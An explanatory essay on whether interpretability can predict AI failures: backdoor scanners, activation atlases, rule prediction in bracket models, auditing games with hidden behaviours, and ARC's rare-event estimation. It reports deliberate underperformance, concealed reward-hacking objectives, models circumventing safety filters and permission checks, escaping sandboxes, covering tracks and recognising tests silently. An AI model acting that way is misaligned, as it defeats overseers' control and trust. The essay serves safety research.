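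A positive result is easier to interpret because Microsoft's scanner reports the suspected trigger phrase. The bank can type that phrase into the test copy of its payment system and see whether the chatbot approves a refund. This test is needed because, if the false alarm rate were really 5%, only about 15% of flagged models from the 1% source would have a backdoor.

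## Can looking inside a model reveal failures nobody planted?

Someone who scans for a backdoor knows to look for a hidden trigger, but many of the failures that should worry the bank are ones that nobody planted and that have no trigger. Suppose its chatbot has learned two useful habits, following instructions in the text it reads and reading error messages carefully before trying again. If a transfer goes through but the payment system still returns the message "repeat the transfer", the chatbot may pay twice. An engineer who inspected each habit separately would find nothing wrong.

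Researchers know what to look for when they have planted a backdoor, but they have no known answer to check against when a failure was not planted. The most convincing evidence is therefore that someone can look inside a model and correctly predict what it will do with an input nobody has tried.

### The whale and the baseball

An early success came from image recognition. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They ran a million photographs through it and recorded the activations for one randomly chosen spot in each. A program arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and averaged them within each square of a grid. For each average, the researchers generated a picture that would produce similar activations, a technique called feature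 visualisation. They also estimated how much each set of activations favours a category:

support for a category ≈ Σ hᵢ × (change in the category's score per unit of hᵢ)

Here each h is an activation. The result is a map of what the network responds to and which category each response favours.

When the researchers compared the activations for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed that one detector seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. This causes no trouble as long as whales and baseballs appear in different photographs. But when the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, the classification changed to "baseball".

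The researchers tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the answer to the intended category in about 2 of 5 cases, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Some pairs of categories did not produce a working patch, and the researchers tested only one network. Automatic searches find patches that work far more reliably. The map also does not show how features combine, and it includes only activations that the sampled photographs produced, so an unusual input could produce activations that do not appear on it.

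### Predicting which rule a model will follow

The baseball exposed a weakness in one network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked a more general question. If two rules fit all the training data, as in Arvan's example about honesty, can researchers tell from a model's internals which rule it will follow on other data?

Researchers trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, a model could get every answer right either by counting the brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers only on strings the researchers held back from training.

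| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| (()))) | No | No | Training |
| ))(( | Yes | No | Testing the rule |

The models differed in number of layers, random seed and some training settings. All of them scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but on new ones some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a small third group answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This third group can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar data. Nobody planted this failure, and no test on familiar strings would have found it.

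To predict which rule a model would follow on new strings, the researchers examined its attention on familiar ones. In a properly nested string read from left to right, the closing brackets so far never outnumber the opening ones. Some attention heads separated positions where this condition failed from those where it held. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This link held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, and predictions based only on the training settings improved when the researchers added the attention patterns.

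The researchers tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some of the predictive heads always attended to the positions that broke the rule. In models with those heads, the change made the model follow the rule less often, as expected if the heads carry it out. But the more common kind of head attended to those positions only if the whole string had too many closing brackets. In models with that kind, the change made the model follow the rule more often. These heads' attention pattern therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though it made the model do so less often.

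A forecaster can therefore use a pattern without knowing whether it causes the behaviour, but an engineer who wants to change the behaviour needs to know. The engineer may not learn much from experiments on familiar data. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings.

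Li and colleagues found a similar predictive pattern in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. But in both experiments, they knew the competing rules in advance and could train many models and observe what each one did. The bank has one chatbot and no list of the rules it might have learned. Individual attention heads also matter less in large models.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditors on larger models by hiding a behaviour in a model without telling the auditors what it is. In one such "auditing game" at Anthropic in 2025, three of four human teams discovered an objective connected with reward hacking that a model's makers had trained it to conceal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention this result in *AuditBench*, along with another game from the same year in which auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify those that were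 deliberately underperforming.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

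The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unformatted text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
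| Opening words for the model's replies, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send the model text and read its replies. Five other tools used the model's internals, and their benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confessing, the five tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

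Some tools helped more with particular models than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance and led it to ask about AI policy. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the auditor discover this. When the auditor made the model write users' messages, many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

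The auditor often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. By contrast, the tool that shifted activations towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have. In a real audit, with no known answer to check against, the auditor would also have to work out which of ten guesses was true.

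It is unclear how well these results apply to failures that nobody planted. Training on one narrow behaviour may leave a concentrated trace inside the model, which would make the behaviour easier to find than one that arose gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes that activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, have not clearly helped auditing agents.

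One related tool has done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate. In a test where agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

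### What developers found before release and in use

Anthropic used the same tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, which a tester who read only its output would have missed. Nobody had planted this behaviour. It matters for forecasting because a model may behave worse when it does not recognise a test, as the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

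Researchers have also used models' internals to interpret behaviour they already knew about. A blog post, *claude mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), summarises Anthropic's findings about early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which covered their tracks in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. This supports the view that the model was hiding something, but the analysis did not predict the episodes.

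Other problems appeared when people used the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports problems found by monitoring internal use. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. It very rarely started other agents with their permission checks switched off. All this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files it should not have had access to.

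The card has a section on the model's internals, but the alignment findings in its executive summary come from behavioural tests, monitoring and outside testers. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents concerned the models' behaviour rather than their internals.

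Some failures appear only after release. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak.

By November 2026, Anthropic had released version 5.2 of both models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the new models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company relies on several kinds of evidence, including interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and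 outside testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts its rating of misalignment risk as still "low", but complains that such ratings ultimately rest on overall impressions of the data.

### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

The methods described so far look for particular failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to calculate from a model's structure how often it will fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the quantity as

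probability of failure = P[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

D is a mix of inputs, M is the model, and C is a rule that gives 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. Plain sampling reveals little about a very small probability. The forecasting methods of Jones and Angell get more information from a sample, but they still require running the model many times.

ARC's early experiments estimated how often a language model would choose a particular token. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, according to a summary of a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*. One method transformed the activations to be uncorrelated, then treated them as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that this can bias the estimate, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1,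 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

ARC then studied simpler networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). These networks have layers of "max" units, like the earlier two-unit network, but with random weights and up to 256 units per layer. Their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

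A single unit shows the idea. If x comes from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(0, x) is exactly

1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.399

An estimate of this average from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The researchers extend the calculation to a whole network by passing a description of the activations from layer to layer. The description contains the average and spread of each activation, how the activations vary together, and corrections for departures from a bell curve. Adding corrections usually improves the estimate but takes more computing.

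With the same amount of computing, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The advantage was largest for rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always have included no cases of the event. The method remained better than the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. The researchers could check these estimates because the networks were small enough to run on about 17 billion inputs.

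Unlike these networks, a chatbot has weights shaped by training, so a method that assumes random weights no longer works well. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structure that training creates from the remaining randomness, which would probably require a record of the training. Customers' messages also don't follow a bell curve or any other known formula. Finally, somebody has to write C as an exact rule, which raises the same difficulty with financial advice as the filter's judge did.

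### Could an explanation ever clear a model?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to overcome these obstacles. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan depends on a conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can always estimate at least as well as random sampling. If so, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet".

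The argument for this approach is that it could reveal failures in contexts that tests don't cover. An engineer who knew how a model worked could calculate when it would stop behaving well, as physicists can calculate when the equations of fluids stop being accurate. Li and colleagues compare such limits to the tolerances that manufacturers specify for well-understood instruments.

Sceptics can argue from the evidence in this section that looking inside a model can give people reason to suspect it but cannot rule out failures. The atlas showed only activations from sampled photographs, and a quarter of the more common kind of bracket head switched to the opposite pattern of attention on new strings. Tools that read internals helped auditors with some models and hindered them with others. If an explanation covers only part of a network, a dangerous interaction may lie in the rest.

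Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". People can follow only a partial account of a network with billions of weights. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts this and looks for explanations that a program can use, even if they are as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, so objections about the limits of human understanding don't apply to them. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such an explanation for a trained language model, and the results so far cover only random networks.

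Understanding mechanisms is not the only route to guarantees. The bank can guarantee its €100 limit on transfers without understanding the chatbot, because a simple rule can detect a breach. For harms that no simple rule can detect, the sceptics are right about today's tools. If someone finds a suspicious mechanism, the bank can test it with an input that should trigger it, as the researchers did with the baseball. But if the search finds nothing, the bank can't calculate how reassuring that is, because nobody knows what share of unplanted failures the tool detects.

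### A fair test

A good explanation of a past failure is weak evidence that a tool can predict new ones, because people can usually find some explanation once they know what happened. In a fair test, auditors would write down their predictions before anyone tries the model in the new context.

Suppose the bank prepares 100 new situations for the test copy of its payment system. One team can talk to the chatbot in its old setting, and another can also examine its internals. Each team records the probability that the chatbot will make an unjustified payment in each situation before the bank runs them. The difference between the teams' prediction scores measures how much examining the internals helped. *Would this change your answer?* evaluates tools in a similar way, by how much they help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour.

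Suppose the chatbot fails in ten of the 100 situations. If the first team gave every situation a 10% probability of failure, its Brier score is 0.09. Suppose the second team gave 60% to ten situations, and the chatbot failed in six of them. It gave 4% to the other 90, and the chatbot failed in four. The second team's score is about 0.062, so looking inside the chatbot helped, although the team missed four of the ten failures.

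The test has to count failed predictions as well as successful ones. Carter and colleagues reported how often ten patches worked, but not how many other comparisons they tried without finding a usable patch. Predictions that the chatbot will behave well matter most, because the bank would rely on them when letting the chatbot handle real money. One hundred situations would be far too few to check a forecast that something happens once in a million transfers. The bank could check the same method on more common failures, but would have to assume the method also works for rare ones.
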